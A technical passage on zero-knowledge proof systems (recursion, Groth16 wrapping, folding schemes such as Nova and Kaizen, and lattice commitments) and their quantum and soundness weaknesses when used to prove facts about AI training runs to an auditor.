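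Checking a proof is a computation, so a prover can prove that it did the check. This is called *recursion*, and RISC Zero's *Recursive Proving* describes how the company's zkVM uses it. A program called *lift* checks one segment proof and produces a new proof that takes a fixed time to check. Another program, *join*, checks two of these new proofs and produces one. For 1,000 segments, 999 joins in ten rounds reduce the proofs to a single one of about 200 kilobytes.

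Recursive proofs need an extra assumption because the theorem about quantum attackers doesn't directly cover them. The theorem treats the hash function as random, and a random function has no formula that one proof could check inside another. Succinct assumes that security doesn't fall as the number of recursive steps grows, and calls this assumption widely accepted.

Recursion also adds code that can have bugs. Blockworks' *Succinct's SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* reports that SP1 had sometimes failed to enforce a flag meant to confirm that a proof covered the whole execution. In a training audit, a similar bug might let a developer present a proof about part of a training run as a proof about the whole run.

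### The last step

To wrap the remaining proof, the prover needs a Groth16 or PlonK circuit that checks it. Most of the circuit recomputes Merkle paths. 0xparti's *Chapter 23* gives an example in which the hash-based proof takes 5 seconds and the wrapper takes 1 more, while Groth16 alone would take minutes. The example assumes a checking circuit of only 1,000 gates, which is too small because the 272-kilobyte FRI proof described earlier has 4,500 hashes in its Merkle paths, and each hash takes many equations.

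The hashes also use the wrong field for Groth16. SP1 and RISC Zero use hash functions that work on 31-bit numbers, while Groth16 on the BN254 curve works on 254-bit numbers. Before wrapping, RISC Zero therefore makes one more hash-based proof with a version of Poseidon that works on 254-bit numbers. SP1 has a similar step, according to Docs.rs' *Crate sp1_prover*.

With wrapping, the Groth16 circuit only checks hash-based proofs, so it stays the same whatever program the zkVM ran. A developer who adds a layer to a model therefore doesn't need a new setup ceremony.

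Succinct's *Proof Types* gives proof sizes of about 260 bytes for Groth16, with both coordinates of each point stored, and about 868 bytes for PlonK. The PlonK step adds about a minute and a half of proving time. Succinct says PlonK takes three to four times as much proving work as Groth16, so the Groth16 step probably takes around half a minute. For RISC Zero, Nomos' *Risc0* gives a Groth16 proof size of 128 bytes, with compressed points.

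| Output | Size | Extra proving time |
|---|---|---|
| List of segment proofs | Grows with the length of the run | None |
| One hash-based proof | About 200 kB (RISC Zero) | Grows with the number of segments |
| Groth16 proof | 128 bytes (RISC Zero), about 260 bytes (SP1) | Probably about 30 seconds (SP1) |
| PlonK proof | About 868 bytes (SP1) | About 90 seconds (SP1) |

Developers wrap proofs this way because verifying them on a blockchain is expensive. Many computers repeat the same check, and on Ethereum the user pays for it in *gas*, a unit that measures computation and storage. SP1's Groth16 proofs take about 270,000 gas to check and its PlonK proofs about 300,000. RISC Zero says it built its wrapper because the size of STARKs makes them hard to verify on a blockchain.

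### The weaker layer decides

The verifier of a wrapped proof sees only the outer proof, which shows that the prover holds a hash-based proof that passes verification. An honest prover has to make that inner proof first, but an attacker who knows the setup secret can forge the outer proof, as described earlier, without an inner proof, a trace or a training run.

RISC Zero rates its segment proofs at 96 bits of security, its recursion proofs at 99 and its Groth16 layer at more than 99. The whole chain therefore has about 96 bits against an attacker without a quantum computer, and the Groth16 wrapper doesn't weaken it. But RISC Zero lists the segment and recursion proofs, which are hash-based, as quantum-safe and the Groth16 layer as not quantum-safe. A quantum attacker could forge the final Groth16 proof however strong the inner proofs are.

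Choosing PlonK over Groth16 probably wouldn't protect against a quantum attack. Succinct recommends PlonK to users who don't trust its Groth16 ceremony, which had 18 contributors, six of them from Succinct. On its page about proof types, Succinct claims that PlonK needs no trusted setup, but PlonK uses the parameters from an older ceremony, Aztec Ignition. According to the same page, SP1's Groth16 parameters also build on that ceremony, so one quantum computation would probably break both.

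The outer proof also needs knowledge soundness. An acceptable inner proof exists even if the developer is lying about the run, so the outer proof is useful only because it shows that the prover has one.

### What the wrapper hides

In some systems, the wrapper also makes the proof zero-knowledge. The inner proof becomes part of the outer proof's witness, which Groth16 hides. SP1 depends on this. RISC Zero designs its inner proofs to be zero-knowledge already, so its wrapper mainly makes the proof smaller.

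A developer that uses SP1 to prove something about training must therefore choose between the wrapped proof and the inner proof. The wrapped proof would keep the developer's weights secret even from a quantum attacker, but it would stop being good evidence once such an attacker could exist. The inner proof might leak information about the weights.

### Google's wrapped proof

Babbush and colleagues at Google faced the same choice for their proof about an unpublished attack they had developed on elliptic-curve cryptography. The proof concerns a quantum circuit, which is a list of operations on qubits rather than a system of equations. The circuit, the main building block of the attack, adds two points on the elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses.

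They wrote a program that reads the secret circuit, publishes its hash, and uses the circuit's bytes to generate 9,024 pseudorandom test inputs. The program simulates the circuit on each input and checks that the answers are right and the circuit stays within the stated size. A circuit that gave wrong answers for more than 1% of inputs would pass all the tests with probability at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. Shor's algorithm still works if the circuit gives a few wrong answers, so the tests don't have to rule them out entirely.

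SP1 proved that this program ran correctly. The run took several billion processor cycles, so SP1 must have split it into hundreds of segments. Babbush and colleagues then wrapped the result in Groth16 because they needed zero knowledge. Their proof therefore relies on the hardness of the problem that their circuit is meant to solve. They call this a "practical irony" and note that the proof is sound for now because no sufficiently large quantum computer exists.

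This hardly matters for Google's claim. Anyone who can forge the proof will have a quantum computer that breaks elliptic curves, and by then nobody will need the proof to believe that such an attack is practical. It matters more for a claim about training, because building a quantum computer in 2045 wouldn't show whether a run in 2027 stayed below 10²⁵ operations.

### A valid proof of a false result

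Two weeks after Google released its proof, Trail of Bits published one for a circuit that supposedly needed no Toffoli gates, the operations that take up most of the effort on a real quantum computer. The circuit contained about six million of them, and parts of it couldn't run on a quantum computer at all. Google's verifier accepted the proof because the program that SP1 ran had miscounted the gates.

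The program wrongly assumed that its private input, which came from the prover, was well formed. It left out some safety checks, presumably because every extra check makes the proof take more computation. It also didn't enforce all the rules that a quantum circuit has to follow. Google then patched the program. Google's revised paper lists a different *verification key*, a fingerprint of the checked program, so anyone who uses the new key will reject the forgery.

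*AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, July 2026) reported a similar fault in a library for OpenVM, another zkVM. The library accepted a value from the prover without fully checking it, so a cheating prover could make any false pairing equation pass. OpenVM's developers fixed this in version 1.6.0. In its documentation, Succinct warns programmers to treat all data from the prover as untrusted, and says that SP1 proves only that a program ran correctly, not that the program itself is correct.

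The plan by Peigné and colleagues is vulnerable to the same kind of mistake, because a public program in a zkVM reads the developer's private specification. Suppose the program calculates the number of operations per step from a batch size in the specification, but doesn't check that the batch size is positive. A developer could enter a negative one, and the compute counter would go down with every step. Replacing elliptic curves with hashes wouldn't prevent this. Experts need to examine the program just as they examine the verifier, and the auditor should accept only the verification key of the version they examined.

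### Does an auditor need the wrapper?

An auditor usually doesn't need the wrapper. She can easily store a 200-kilobyte proof and check it on her own computer. Even over the 10-kilobit-per-second connection in the earlier example, the proof would arrive in less than three minutes. Succinct recommends its compressed hash-based proofs for users who care about size but don't verify on a blockchain.

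*Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1* (Gold, 2025) rules out wrappers with a trusted setup even for proofs of Ethereum's own blocks. It proposes that the computers that validate blocks check these proofs in their own software, outside the blockchain. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) also asked the teams building such provers to describe their recursion and sketch why it is sound by the end of May 2026.

Leaving out the wrapper gives the auditor a proof that relies only on hashes if the developer uses RISC Zero, but not if the developer uses SP1, because of the elliptic-curve memory check mentioned earlier. The prover has to show that each value the program reads is the last one it wrote to that address. Roh and Rothblum (2024) explain in *SP1 V4 Turbo* that SP1 does this by comparing two collections of memory entries. It turns each entry into a point on an elliptic curve and adds up the points.

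Suppose one collection contains entries that become the points 3G and 5G. SP1 can add them in any order and get 8G. Two other entries that become 2G and 6G would give the same total, but normally nobody can find such a match because they see only the points, not the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 6. A quantum attacker could calculate those numbers and search for a match, and SP1's check would then no longer rule out a program that "reads" values it never wrote.

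Skipping the wrapper also changes which software the auditor has to trust. EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (October 2026) reported that SP1's Rust verifier could accept data whose dimensions didn't match the ones declared in the proof. The flaw affected hash-based proofs that users gave directly to the verifier, as an auditor who skips the wrapper would.

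A developer could instead publish both proofs, so that a blockchain can check the small one and an auditor the large one. But the auditor gains no security from checking both. If someone found a weakness in Poseidon and forged the inner proof, they could wrap the forgery in the normal way and both proofs would pass. To protect against a failure in either family, the developer would have to prove the original computation twice, once with each kind of proof. If the inner proof isn't zero-knowledge, publishing it could also expose the developer's secrets.

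### Zero knowledge from hashes

*VEIL* (Dalal, Hemo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to add zero knowledge to hash-based proofs without elliptic curves. A Groth16 wrapper takes a lot of computation because it has to recompute all the hashes in the inner proof. But the verifier needs those hashes only to check the commitments and their openings. The rest of her work, as in the sumcheck example, is addition and multiplication. VEIL hides the committed data with random masks and puts only this arithmetic into a small zero-knowledge proof, so the prover doesn't have to prove that the hashes are correct.

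For a trace of 2²⁹ numbers, about 2 gigabytes, Dalal and colleagues measured 3% more prover time, 22% more verifier time and a 12% larger proof. A 200-kilobyte proof would grow to about 224 kilobytes, which is fine for an auditor but too large for a blockchain that needs a proof of a few hundred bytes.

Succinct plans to replace SP1's Groth16 wrapper with VEIL. In the company's blog post, also called *VEIL*, Dalal and Hemo say that full quantum resistance will take other changes. These would have to include a change to the memory check.

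Other companies are also building general-purpose provers meant to resist quantum attacks. Microsoft introduced one in October (Potts 2026, *Magnetar brings faster, simpler, quantum-ready zero-knowledge proofs*). In late November, LayerZero announced a hash-based version of its prover Jolt Pro (Chowdhary 2026, *LayerZero Adds Hash-Based Proving to Jolt Pro*).

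## Folding thousands of training steps into one proof

An auditor who checks only a random sample of steps can miss the one where a developer swaps in a different model. To rule that out, the developer has to prove every step and show that each one starts from the weights the previous one produced. *Incrementally verifiable computation* (IVC) does this with a single proof that the developer updates after every step. The proof covers the whole run so far, and its size and verification time do not grow with the number of steps.

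### Why training suits IVC

In the formal definition, a fixed function F takes the current state and a private input and produces the next state. The proof shows that the prover knows private inputs that lead from the first state to the last in exactly n applications of F. In training, F is one update, the private input is the weights and a batch of data, and the state could be a fingerprint of the weights plus a compute counter. The auditor needs only the first state, the last state, n and the proof.

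The developer doesn't have to decide in advance how long to train. If the model stops improving at step 80,000, the developer can stop and hand over the current proof. The developer can also resume training later and continue from the same proof.

A single proof of the whole run would be simpler, but most succinct proof systems have to load the entire trace into memory at once, as Garg, Goel and colleagues explain in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. In one attempt they cite, proving the training of a linear model ran out of memory at 2,000 examples. Their own system, which uses hashes and avoids elliptic curves, reads the trace from disk as needed. It proved the training of a logistic regression (a very simple classifier) on 262,144 records. The training takes about a second, while proving it took about 70 minutes, not counting a preparatory phase they didn't time.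 The proof is also large, at up to 350 MB.

### Checking the last proof or folding the last step

The older way to build IVC is full recursion. At each step, the prover proves that the step is correct and that a valid proof exists for all earlier steps. This means writing the whole verifier as equations, which takes more than a million gates for Fractal, a hash-based system, according to *Accumulation Without Homomorphism*. The prover also has to make a complete succinct proof at every step.

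*Nova*, by Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla, avoids both overheads. It *folds* each step into a running claim instead of proving the step before moving on. Folding turns two claims of the same form into one claim of the same size. Except with negligible probability, the new claim is true only if both old ones were. After a million steps there is still only one running claim, and the prover makes one succinct proof at the end. Folding adds about 20,000 equations to each step.

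A training step can have billions of equations, so even a million extra ones would hardly matter. The bigger saving comes from not having to finish a proof after every step. For steps with about a million equations on a 16-core server, folding took about 1 microsecond per equation, compared with 24 for a complete succinct proof. The final proof was 8–9 kB.

### One fold with numbers

Suppose each step has one equation, a · b = c, modulo 17. The first step has the values (a, b, c) = (2, 3, 6). The second has (4, 5, 3), since 4 · 5 = 20, which is 3 modulo 17.

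The obvious way to combine them is to multiply the second step by a random number r and add it to the first. With r = 2 this gives (10, 13, 12), but 10 · 13 = 130, which is 11 instead of 12. Multiplying out shows what went wrong:

(a₁ + ra₂)(b₁ + rb₂) = a₁b₁ + r(a₁b₂ + a₂b₁) + r²a₂b₂.

The middle term mixes the two steps, and the last term contains r² where c₁ + rc₂ has only r. Nova makes room for both by relaxing the equation to

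a · b = u · c + E.

An ordinary step has u = 1 and E = 0. To fold two claims, the prover sets u = u₁ + ru₂ and E = E₁ + rT + r²E₂, where T is the *cross term*:

T = a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ − u₁c₂ − u₂c₁.

In the example, T = 10 + 12 − 3 − 6 = 13, u = 3 and E = 2 · 13 = 26, which is 9 modulo 17. Then u · c + E = 36 + 9 = 45, which is 11 modulo 17, as required. The result has the same form as the original claims, so the prover can fold a third step into it, then a fourth.

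The prover has to commit to T before seeing r. Suppose the second step is false, with c₂ = 4. A cheating prover who knew that r would be 2 could send T = 10, and the folded equation would hold. If r turned out to be 5, the same T would fail. For any T, the folded equation holds for at most two values of r when the step is false, out of about 2²⁵⁴ in practice.

With more equations, E and T become lists with one entry per equation, and the prover has to keep the running E. The sampled proof for Llama 3.1 405B described earlier has 2.6 × 10¹³ equations, so its E would take about 830 terabytes at 32 bytes per entry. A developer would have to fold smaller pieces, such as single layers, which suit folding because they have the same shape.

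### Folding needs commitments that add up

The verifier checks the fold using only commitments to a, b, c and T. In IVC, the next step's equations include this check, so it must take little computation.

With Pedersen commitments, the checker can compute the commitment to the folded values from the commitments to the two steps, without knowing the values themselves. Without their random masks, the commitments to the two honest steps are 2P₁ + 3P₂ + 6P₃ and 4P₁ + 5P₂ + 3P₃. The first plus twice the second is 10P₁ + 13P₂ + 12P₃, which is the commitment to the folded values (10, 13, 12). Merkle roots can't be combined this way, because the hash of (10, 13, 12) has no usable relation to the hashes of (2, 3, 6) and (4, 5, 3).

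Nova therefore needs elliptic curves, and a quantum computer could break it. Suppose the attacker again uses the false step with c₂ = 4, but sends the correct cross term, which is now 12. With r = 2, u is 3, E is 7 and the folded commitment is 10P₁ + 13P₂ + 14P₃. The values (10, 13, 14) don't satisfy the relaxed equation. But if a quantum computer has found that P₂ = 5P₁, the attacker can open the same commitment to (11, 6, 14), which satisfies the equation because 11 · 6 = 66 and 3 · 14 + 7 = 49 are equal modulo 17. As with Hyrax, this one relation would let the attacker forge any run that uses the same points.

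*HyperNova*, a successor to Nova, can fold several claims at once. It also adds zero knowledge by folding in a random claim. Nova's running claim can leak private data, so the developer has to keep it secret until the final proof. Nova's original software is still in use, and docs.rs' *nova-snark 0.75.0* lists experimental support for another successor, NeutronNova.

### Folding with Merkle trees

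*Accumulation Without Homomorphism* replaces adding commitments with spot checks. The prover encodes each list with an error-correcting code before committing to it with a Merkle tree. To fold two lists, the prover commits to the encoded result and opens all three trees at random positions. With the code from the Ligero example and r = 2, the encoded rows (1, 2, 3, 5) and (3, 4, 7, 11) fold to (7, 10, 17, 27). A checker who picks the last position confirms that 5 + 2 · 11 = 27.

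A cheater can still change a small share of the positions without getting caught. After one fold this is harmless, because the code corrects the errors. But over many folds, the cheater can start with an invalid table and shift it a little each time until it is valid. So the designer has to set a maximum number of consecutive folds in advance and make the checks strict enough for that number.

A long run can stay within the limit if the prover combines the steps in a tree instead of a chain. At rate 1/2, the code can correct errors in up to a quarter of the positions, so a tree with 20 levels can allow a drift of at most 1.25% per level. For about a million steps (2²⁰) and 100 bits of security, the numbers come out roughly like this:

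| Claims combined at once | Levels | Random positions per combination | Merkle paths per combination | Merkle paths for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5,500 | 17,000 | 17 billion |
| 16 | 5 | 1,350 | 23,000 | 1.6 billion |
| 1,024 | 2 | 520 | 530,000 | 0.55 billion |

A wide, shallow tree takes less work overall, but each combination becomes very large. The prover can shrink each combination by putting many lists into one Merkle tree, so that a single path opens the same position in all of them. The prover then has to store many unfinished claims until the claims they will be combined with are ready. Alternatively, it can fold for a few levels and switch to full recursion above that.

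The depth limit comes from this way of checking and doesn't apply to every hash-based scheme. Resistance to quantum attackers is plausible but unproven here, because the security proof covers only attackers who make classical queries to the hash function. Lattice commitments are a third option, because they can be added together as long as the numbers stay small.

### Kaizen

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, the main attempt to build IVC for neural network training. Kaizen uses full recursion, adapted to training. For each iteration of gradient descent, the prover makes a sumcheck-based proof of the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, then combines it with the proof of all earlier iterations. To keep the recursion small, Kaizen uses polynomial commitments that the prover can aggregate across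 iterations. After each iteration, the developer has a commitment to the current model and a proof of all the training so far.

They tested it on VGG-11, an image network, with 10 million parameters and batches of 16 images:

| | Kaizen |
|---|---|
| Proving time per iteration | 22 minutes |
| Proof size, for any number of iterations | 1.36 MB |
| Verification time, for any number of iterations | 0.1 seconds |
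| Speed compared with generic recursion | 43 times faster |
| Prover's memory compared with generic recursion | At least 224 times less |

Generic recursion would thus take almost 16 hours per iteration. These figures are from the February 2024 version, and the 15-minute figure mentioned earlier is probably from a later one.

*Orion's Ascent*, by Hirner, Krieger and colleagues, reports that Kaizen commits with Orion, the hash-based scheme that Expander also offers. Kaizen therefore has no elliptic-curve weakness for Shor's algorithm to exploit. Committing also takes a much larger share of the proving time in Kaizen than in Expander. For AlexNet, another image network, with batches of 16, committing took 234 of the 474 seconds. Special hardware cut that to 0.7 seconds, roughly halving the total.

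However, Orion has had serious problems unrelated to quantum computers. Its designers repaired one flaw that made false statements provable, but den Hollander and Slamanig (2024) showed that the repaired version was still unsound and demonstrated practical attacks. The code published with their paper, *A Crack in the Firmament* (2025), forges proofs for randomly generated systems and should succeed every time. They also repaired Orion again and report that the new version's proofs are smaller than those claimed for the original. Kaizen appeared five months before they announced the attacks, and it is unclear whether its own version of Orion has the flaw. Because a forger might need only a laptop, an auditor would have to settle that question before accepting a Kaizen proof.

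### A million steps

Peigné and colleagues describe a frontier training run as millions of forward and backward passes. At 22 minutes per step, Kaizen would take 42 years to prove a million steps one after another, which would cost about $730,000 at $2 per machine-hour. The network in question is so small that one GPU could probably do the training in a few hours.

Proving steps in parallel takes less time but no less computation. Training steps have to run in order, but once the developer has recorded the weights at every step, it can prove the steps in any order. For 10 million parameters at 4 bytes each, a million copies of the weights take 40 terabytes. The developer could cut the run into 1,000 chains of 1,000 steps and prove each chain on its own machine, which would take about 15 days. The auditor would get 1,000 proofs totaling 1.36 GB and could check them in under two minutes. She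 would also have to check that each chain starts from the model commitment the previous one ended with.

The developer could also merge the chains into a single proof if the proof system can combine any two running claims. *ZKTorch* (2025) does this for pairing-based proofs of neural network inference. The protocol it builds on, Mira, could only add one new proof at a time to a running claim, so the work was sequential. ZKTorch first turns each new proof into its own running claim, so that any two claims can merge. This reduced proving time by up to a factor of six.

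An auditor may not need the training steps combined into one proof. At the average speed of zkDL, by Sun and colleagues, proving a million updates of a different network of about the same size would take 10 days on one GPU. The proofs would total 8.7 GB and take the auditor 53 hours to check. That is far more work for the auditor than with Kaizen, but still manageable, and this approach saves the developer decades of machine time. The comparison is rough because the hardware and networks differ. Unlike Kaizen, zkDL relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum attacker could forge its proofs.

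### Soundness over long chains

Each step gives a cheater another chance to get a false step through by luck. The total risk is at most the sum of the risks at each step, so a million steps reduce security by at most 20 bits. If a false step gets through with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the chance that any of a million false steps gets through is below 2⁻⁸⁰. A designer can compensate with slightly stricter checks.

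Knowledge soundness is harder to prove. The extractor has to recover the private values of every step, working backwards from the final proof. To undo one of Nova's folds, it needs three successful runs of the prover with different random numbers. Each of those runs requires undoing the next fold first, so the work roughly triples with every step. Twenty steps take about 3.5 billion runs, and 1,000 steps take more than 10⁴⁷⁰. An extractor that slow doesn't establish soundness, so Kothapalli and colleagues guarantee it only for a constant number of steps. The same restriction applies to all known general methods of recursion, unless designers make stronger assumptions about how fast an extractor can run.

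No known attack exploits this gap at any chain length. *Accumulation Without Homomorphism* calls the restriction largely theoretical for earlier schemes and contrasts it with its own scheme's depth limit, beyond which there is a real attack. A developer who wants to stay closer to what the theorems cover can use a tree here too. Twenty levels are enough for a million steps, but even at that depth the extractor is very slow.

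## Lattice-based proofs

Nova needs commitments that can be added, which rules out Merkle roots. Commitments based on *lattices* can be added and, unlike those based on elliptic curves, have no known efficient quantum attack. However, they bind the prover only if the committed numbers are small, and adding lists of numbers makes them bigger.

### The short integer solution problem

A lattice-based commitment can be computed with a public random matrix. Suppose the matrix has the rows (1, 5, 3, 11) and (6, 2, 13, 9), and arithmetic is modulo 17. To commit to the list (1, 1, 1, 1), the prover multiplies it entry by entry with each row and adds up the results. The first row gives 20, which reduces to 3, and the second gives 30, which reduces to 13, so the commitment is (3, 13). Miklós Ajtai introduced this construction in 1996. It needs no secret setup, because anyone can generate the matrix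 by hashing a public string.

If the list could contain any numbers, the prover could easily find another list with the same commitment, such as (10, 2, 0, 0), because there are only two equations for four unknowns. The prover therefore also has to show that the entries are small, say 0 or 1.

A cheater then needs two short lists with the same commitment. Their difference is a short list that gives zero with every row. Finding such a list, other than all zeros, is the *short integer solution* (SIS) problem. Nguyen's *Towards Fast Verification* explains that the commitment is binding as long as SIS is hard. In the small example, a cheater can try all 80 nonzero lists made of −1, 0 and 1. One of them, (1, 1, 0, 1), gives 17 with both rows, so (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 0) are both valid openings of the same commitment.

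Real matrices have far more columns, and the best known algorithms take exponential time even on a quantum computer. The lists that give zero with every row form a regular grid in many dimensions, called a lattice.

Most practical schemes replace each number with a polynomial of, say, 64 coefficients and set X⁶⁴ to −1. The matrix then takes 1/64 of the space, and the problem is called *Module-SIS*. The extra structure might help an attacker, though nobody has found a way to gain much from it.

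### Keeping the numbers small

Suppose the prover also commits to (0, 1, 0, 1), which gives (16, 11). To fold the two lists with the random number 3, the prover multiplies (1, 1, 1, 1) by 3 and adds the result to the new list, which gives (3, 4, 3, 4). The verifier does the same with the commitments, computing (16, 11) + 3 · (3, 13), and gets (8, 16), the commitment to (3, 4, 3, 4).

The largest entry has grown from 1 to 4. If the prover folds in another list the same way, entries can reach 7, and the verifier has to accept numbers of that size. But then she also has to accept (10, 2, 0, 0) as an opening of (3, 13), because 10 is the same as −7 modulo 17. The commitment no longer binds the prover to one list, and a larger modulus only allows more folds before this happens.

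The remedy is *decomposition*. The prover writes each entry in binary and splits the list into its digits:

(3, 4, 3, 4) = (1, 0, 1, 0) + 2 · (1, 0, 1, 0) + 4 · (0, 1, 0, 1).

The prover commits to the three lists of digits, and the verifier checks that the commitments, weighted by 1, 2 and 4, sum to (8, 16). The next fold starts again from lists of zeros and ones, so the numbers don't keep growing with each fold.

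A cheater could still use "digits" that add up correctly but aren't small, so the prover also needs a *range check*. For example, x(x − 1) is zero only if x is 0 or 1, and a sumcheck can show that it is zero for every entry. Larger digits need polynomials of higher degree, which take more work. Much of the research on lattice-based proofs is about reducing the work this check takes.

### Small proofs from LaBRADOR to Akita

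*LaBRADOR*, by Beullens and Seiler, describes the first lattice-based proof system with smaller proofs than hash-based systems. The prover cuts the witness into parts, commits to each part, folds them together with small random multipliers and decomposes the result. It then repeats the process with the result as a new, shorter witness. Ignoring constants, each round reduces n numbers to about n^(2/3), so a billion numbers become a million and then 10,000. Six or seven rounds work best in practice. The last message takes up most of the proof, so proof size hardly depends on the size of the statement. With a modulus of about 32 bits, a proof is 47 KB for 2¹⁰ constraints and 58 KB for 2²⁰.

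LaBRADOR uses 256 random sums of the witness entries instead of an exact range check. Each sum adds a given entry with probability 1/4, subtracts it with probability 1/4 and leaves it out with probability 1/2. If one entry is a million and the others are tiny, about half the sums come out near a million or minus a million. The test measures the size of the witness only to within a factor of about two, so the designer has to choose a modulus that allows for this.

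LaBRADOR isn't zero-knowledge by itself, although a small extra protocol can mask the witness. For an auditor, the bigger drawback is that verification time is proportional to the statement's size. Later polynomial commitments reduce this time. In Greyhound (2024), verification work is proportional to the square root of the polynomial's size, which is about 4,096 for a weight matrix with 17 million entries, before constant factors. *Hachi* (Nguyen, O'Rourke and Zhang, 2026) uses a sumcheck to make verification 12.5 times faster than in Greyhound. *Grand Danois* (Kallesoe and Khoshakhlagh, 2026) reduces verification work below the square root, but it relies on a newer assumption and its proof sizes are only estimates.

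| Scheme | Proof size | How the verifier's work grows | Known efficient quantum attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KZG | 48 bytes | Constant | Yes |
| FRI, rate 1/2 | 211 KiB for 2²⁰ coefficients | Far more slowly than the polynomial | No |
| LaBRADOR | 58 KB for 2²⁰ constraints | In proportion to the statement | No |
| Hachi | About 55 KB | With the square root | No |
| Grand Danois | 80–90 KB for 2³² coefficients (estimate) | Far more slowly than the polynomial | No |

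At 2²⁰, the LaBRADOR proof is about a quarter of the size of the FRI proof but 1,200 times the size of a KZG opening. The comparison is slightly unfair to LaBRADOR because its proof covers a whole system of equations rather than one value of a polynomial. In *Polynomial Commitments from Lattices*, Cini, Malavolta and colleagues get proofs half the size of FRI's at 2²⁰ and prove their scheme sound against quantum attackers.

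The most advanced software is Lattice Jolt, a zkVM released in September 2026. It replaces the elliptic-curve commitments of an existing zkVM, Jolt, with a lattice scheme called Akita. Akita's proofs take 65–80 KB, according to LayerZero (2026), the company that led the work on the scheme. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* reports that a complete Jolt proof takes under 100 KB, compared with 200 to 600 KB or more for other quantum-resistant zkVMs.

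Lattice Jolt is also faster than the elliptic-curve version. On a MacBook's CPU it proves over 2 million instructions per second, up from about 1 million, and with the laptop's GPU it proves over 10 million, up from about 4 million. Most of the speedup comes from using 128-bit numbers instead of 256-bit ones. The developers disagree about memory: LayerZero says that Akita roughly halves it, while a16z crypto reports a one-third reduction, from 300 to 200 bytes per instruction. All these figures come from organisations promoting the product. At its release, Lattice Jolt also lacked zero knowledge, which a companion paper was supposed to add.

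Lattice-based proofs are easy to get wrong. In April 2026, zkSecurity (2026) reviewed several implementations of LaBRADOR on GitHub and found three of them broken; the worst had only one bit of security. The developers had chosen parameters that work well in other lattice-based protocols, such as a power-of-two modulus. With such a modulus, the verifier can miss errors. Suppose the modulus is 16 and an equation is off by 8. If the verifier multiplies the error by a random number, the result is zero whenever that number is even, so she misses the error half the time.

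### Folding with lattices

Boneh and Chen's LatticeFold (2024) was the first folding scheme built on these commitments. It works with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, and its range check is a sumcheck like the one above. The company Nethermind has implemented it and published benchmarks in *Latticefold and lattice based operations performance report*. A year later, LatticeFold+ replaced the range check with one that takes less computation.

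Both schemes do their arithmetic on polynomials instead of single numbers. This is slow, and it forces the prover to fold several copies of the same equations at once. That restriction would matter less for a neural network than for most programs, because the network applies the same equations to every token. LatticeFold also doesn't work with the Goldilocks field, a 64-bit field that many hash-based provers use.

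*Neo*, by Nguyen and Setty (2025), does work with Goldilocks. Its commitments are *pay-per-bit*, so committing to a list of single bits takes 1/32 of the work of committing to an equally long list of 32-bit numbers. Neo can still fold only copies of the same equations. Nguyen and Setty (2026) remove that restriction too in *Neo and SuperNeo*. They also argue that lattices are better than hashes for folding because checking a hash-based fold takes many more equations.

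SuperNeo's messages leak information about the folded values, so a developer couldn't show them to an auditor without more protection. Cryptographers have made a first version that hides the values, but so far it needs a verifier who interacts with the prover during the proof.

Other new schemes try to reduce range checking. *Cyclo* (Garreta, Lipmaa and colleagues, 2026) checks the ranges only partially and improves on LatticeFold+ in several respects. Some of these newer schemes let the numbers grow a little with every fold. If each fold adds at most 1,000 and the limit is 2³⁰, the prover can do about a million folds. A developer would therefore have to decide the maximum length of a training run in advance, as with the hash-based folding described earlier. *Lova* (Fenzi, Knabenhans and colleagues) takes a more cautious approach by avoiding the polynomial structure altogether, and has a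 proof-of-concept implementation.

### What lattices could do for training proofs

A developer who wants one proof for a million training steps could use a lattice-based folding scheme much as they would use Nova, but without relying on elliptic curves. Small numbers are also common in machine learning. Liang and colleagues, for example, commit to an integer copy of the weights, the intermediate values of every layer and the final score. When the work of committing is proportional to the number of bits, 8-bit weights would take about half as much work as 16-bit ones.

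That is an advantage over hashes, but not over elliptic curves, because multiplying a curve point by a small number is also quick. The advantage over hashes disappears when the numbers are large. Nethermind's *Ajtai vs Merkle vs Pedersen* compared commitments to 65,536 numbers and found a lattice commitment about twice as fast as a Merkle tree for small numbers, but two to three times slower for large ones. A Merkle tree of that size took about 56 milliseconds on one processor core, including the encoding. Training needs more precise, and therefore larger, numbers than inference. And a prover like Expander spends so little of its time on commitments that even instant ones would hardly help.

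Nobody seems to have proved a neural network workload with lattice commitments yet. Xia and colleagues list nine systems for proving inference, training or properties of a model, and mention lattices only as an emerging alternative. The closest candidate is *Jolt Atlas* (2026), which came out seven months before Lattice Jolt. It adapts Jolt from processor instructions to the large tables of numbers in neural networks, and handles small language models such as GPT-2. LayerZero says any proof system can adopt Akita, so combining Akita with Jolt Atlas looks feasible.

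Lattice Jolt can in principle run a neural network as an ordinary program, but this would be very slow. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 7 billion multiplications per token. At three instructions per multiplication, a prover that handles 10 million instructions per second would take 35 minutes per token. At 200 bytes per instruction, it would also need about 4 terabytes of memory. zkLLM, which has special methods for matrix products, takes less than a second per token on a data-centre GPU.

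### How much to trust the assumption

The case for Module-SIS is that much of the world already depends on it or on closely related problems. The US signature standard ML-DSA relies on Module-SIS and Module-LWE, and ML-KEM, which protects a large share of web connections, relies on Module-LWE. Ajtai also proved that solving random SIS problems is at least as hard as finding fairly short vectors in *any* lattice of a somewhat smaller dimension, but the parameters that designers use in practice are too small for this theorem to guarantee much.

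a16z crypto argues that hash-based proofs aren't automatically the cautious choice, given how many of them rely on Poseidon and on conjectures about codes. This is a fair criticism of the systems in use, but an auditor can insist on a design that avoids both. A lattice-based proof needs a secure hash function as well, for the Fiat–Shamir transform, so it depends on the lattice problem in addition to the hash. Beullens and Seiler themselves describe the assumptions behind hash-based proofs as weaker. Lattices are more attractive when the alternative is a long chain of recursive proofs that rely on Poseidon.

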